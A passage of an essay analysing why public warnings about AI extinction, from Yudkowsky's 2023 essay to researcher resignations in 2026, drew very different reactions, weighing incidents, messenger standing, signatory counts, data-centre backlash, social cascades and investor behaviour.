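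Sceptics were still publishing serious arguments. Cal Newport called superintelligence a fairy tale in September, and at the end of November Pinker (2026) published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, that set out to separate AI safety from AI doom. The title recalls a comic song by Tom Lehrer from the 1950s about everyone dying in a nuclear war, which listeners laughed at even though they knew nuclear weapons were real.

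### Four explanations

There are four obvious explanations for why people took some warnings more seriously than others. People may have seen AI do something alarming. The person giving the warning may have had more standing. More people may have signed it. Or people may have used AI so much that they no longer found its abilities hard to believe. The table lists these explanations alongside six of the moments.

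| Moment | Reception | Recent public incident | Who gave the warning | How many | Everyday use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay, March 2023 | Laughter at the White House | None | A researcher few outsiders knew | One | New |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | "Extremely seriously" | None | Leading scientists and company heads | Hundreds | New |
| Safety report at the Paris summit, February 2025 | A back room | Only laboratory tests | Leading scientists | About 100 | Common |
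| Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | About 1 million views | None on the scale of July's | A safety researcher | One | Very common |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Less political response than Coxon's post | Break-ins | Senior staff and founders | Over 1,100 | Very common |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | 150 million views and a quick response from senators | Break-ins | A researcher, then senior colleagues | One, then a few more | Very common |

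The explanation that visible incidents changed how warnings were received fits 2026 best. Sharma and Coxon resigned from Anthropic seven months apart, each with a dire warning, and the break-ins happened in between. In The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Coxon says that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements between American companies to slow down more viable. But no incident preceded the grave answer of May 2023. And if a break-in were enough, the July letter should have had at least as much effect as Coxon's post, since it came sooner after the attack.

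The standing of the people giving the warnings could explain the change in May 2023, when Hinton and the company heads replaced Yudkowsky as the messengers. It explains September 2026 less well, because Coxon was less eminent than Hinton, who had resigned from Google in 2023. Hubinger's support gave Coxon's claim more authority, but people were already sharing the post before Hubinger replied. Coxon may have been credible for a different reason. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have received any of his shares, and he said he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes it harder to dismiss him personally as a salesman, though critics such as Philip Ball in Prospect still called the story of AI destroying humanity an invention of the industry.

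The number of signatories could explain why Jean-Pierre answered one question soberly and laughed at the next, but not why one man's post did more than a letter from 1,100 people. The letter asked for tools to pace development, which sounds procedural. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone, and he said it as he walked out. People may find one person's decision easier to grasp than a list of names.

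Everyday use of AI grew throughout the period, so by itself it can't explain why the subject became less prominent in Paris. It also can't have changed enough between February and September 2026 to account for 150 times as many views. It may have had a more gradual effect. Someone who has watched an AI agent do a day's work in ten minutes can't easily believe that machines are too weak to be dangerous, though people also stop fearing most things they use every day.

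Lichtenberg suggests a fifth explanation that has little to do with extinction. In February and March 2026, American opinion turned against data centres, the huge buildings that house the computers AI runs on. By September, 64% of people in one survey thought it was a bad idea to build them rapidly, and 77% worried that their electricity would cost more. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and Coxon resigned when many people were already angry with the industry. If Lichtenberg is right, critics of data centres made the public more receptive to warnings about extinction, even though some of those critics ridicule them.

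### One run of history

Nobody can tell from these events which explanation is right, because several things changed at once. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, there were break-ins, anger about data centres grew, and senior staff became willing to speak. The events also influenced one another. The employees wrote their letter after the Hugging Face attack, and Hubinger might have kept quiet in September if so many colleagues had not signed it in July. So the break-ins could have made Coxon's warning more believable, or merely led more eminent people to support it.

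Luck also matters. Lichtenberg describes two kinds of cascade. In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so they repeat it more. In an information cascade, people see that many others have accepted a claim and copy them instead of using their own judgement. Either can begin with an accident, such as which well-known account happens to share a post first. Both can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience isn't evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

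An experiment published in 2006 shows how much luck can affect what becomes popular. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some listeners chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest were split into eight groups and could see how many times each song had been downloaded within their own group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise the results varied widely. One song that came 26th among listeners who saw no download counts came first in one group and 40th in another.

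The sociologists could see the effect of luck because they had eight groups that started out alike, but 2026 happened only once. If that September could be repeated seven times, Coxon's post might reach 100 million people every time, or it might usually do no better than Sharma's.

Researchers could still test some of the explanations separately. They could show people the same warning and randomly vary three things: whether the page also mentions the July break-in, whether the warning comes from a Nobel laureate or an unknown employee, and whether it has one signature or a thousand. Of the eight resulting versions, four would mention the break-in and four wouldn't. Comparing those two groups would measure the break-in's effect, since the other two factors would be balanced between them. The experiment would show what makes individual readers take a warning seriously, but not what makes senators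 do so, because senators also watch one another and the polls.

### Heard, believed and acted on

Someone can take a warning seriously without believing it, as Schneier did when he signed the statement. In September, Axios's writers called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it would be reckless to ignore people who could see models that the public couldn't.

People can also believe a warning and carry on. Hubinger, who put the risk above 10%, kept working at Anthropic. He may have thought he could better reduce the danger from inside. According to Axios, the companies were moving at full speed while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

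Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% above their initial price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls this "both perverse and sensible". Investors could have bought the shares whether or not they believed the warnings. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that otherwise the shares will double. Money in the bank would be no use to her if everyone died, and the shares would earn her more if everyone survived, so she should buy them however likely she thinks extinction is. The price is better evidence of whether investors expected governments to stop the company, and apparently they didn't.

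They had some reason for that. President Trump accepted voluntary promises from AI companies, but on 26 September, according to CBS News, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, but it was far from becoming law. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress couldn't wait until 2027.

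Some officials slowed the industry for their own reasons. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Most of these opponents were probably thinking about electricity bills, but building fewer data centres could delay a superintelligence whatever the motive.

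Meanwhile, AI executives who called for caution became a new target of the jokes. On 30 November Sam Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing down. *We Did Warn You* (therandomarchivist, 2026), a satire set in 2031, shows the last survivors huddled round a radio in a Canadian forest. Altman and Amodei come on the air to remind them that both men had published excellent essays about exactly this, and Altman particularly recommends the fourth paragraph.

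In 2023 Doocy told the White House that the warning sounded crazy. The satirist puts the odds of things going horribly wrong at about 50/50, and his joke works only if the warning might be true. The joke is about the people who gave the warning and then went back to work. He mentions an October Washington Post report that found little sign of an industry-wide slowdown after earlier calls for one by AI executives.
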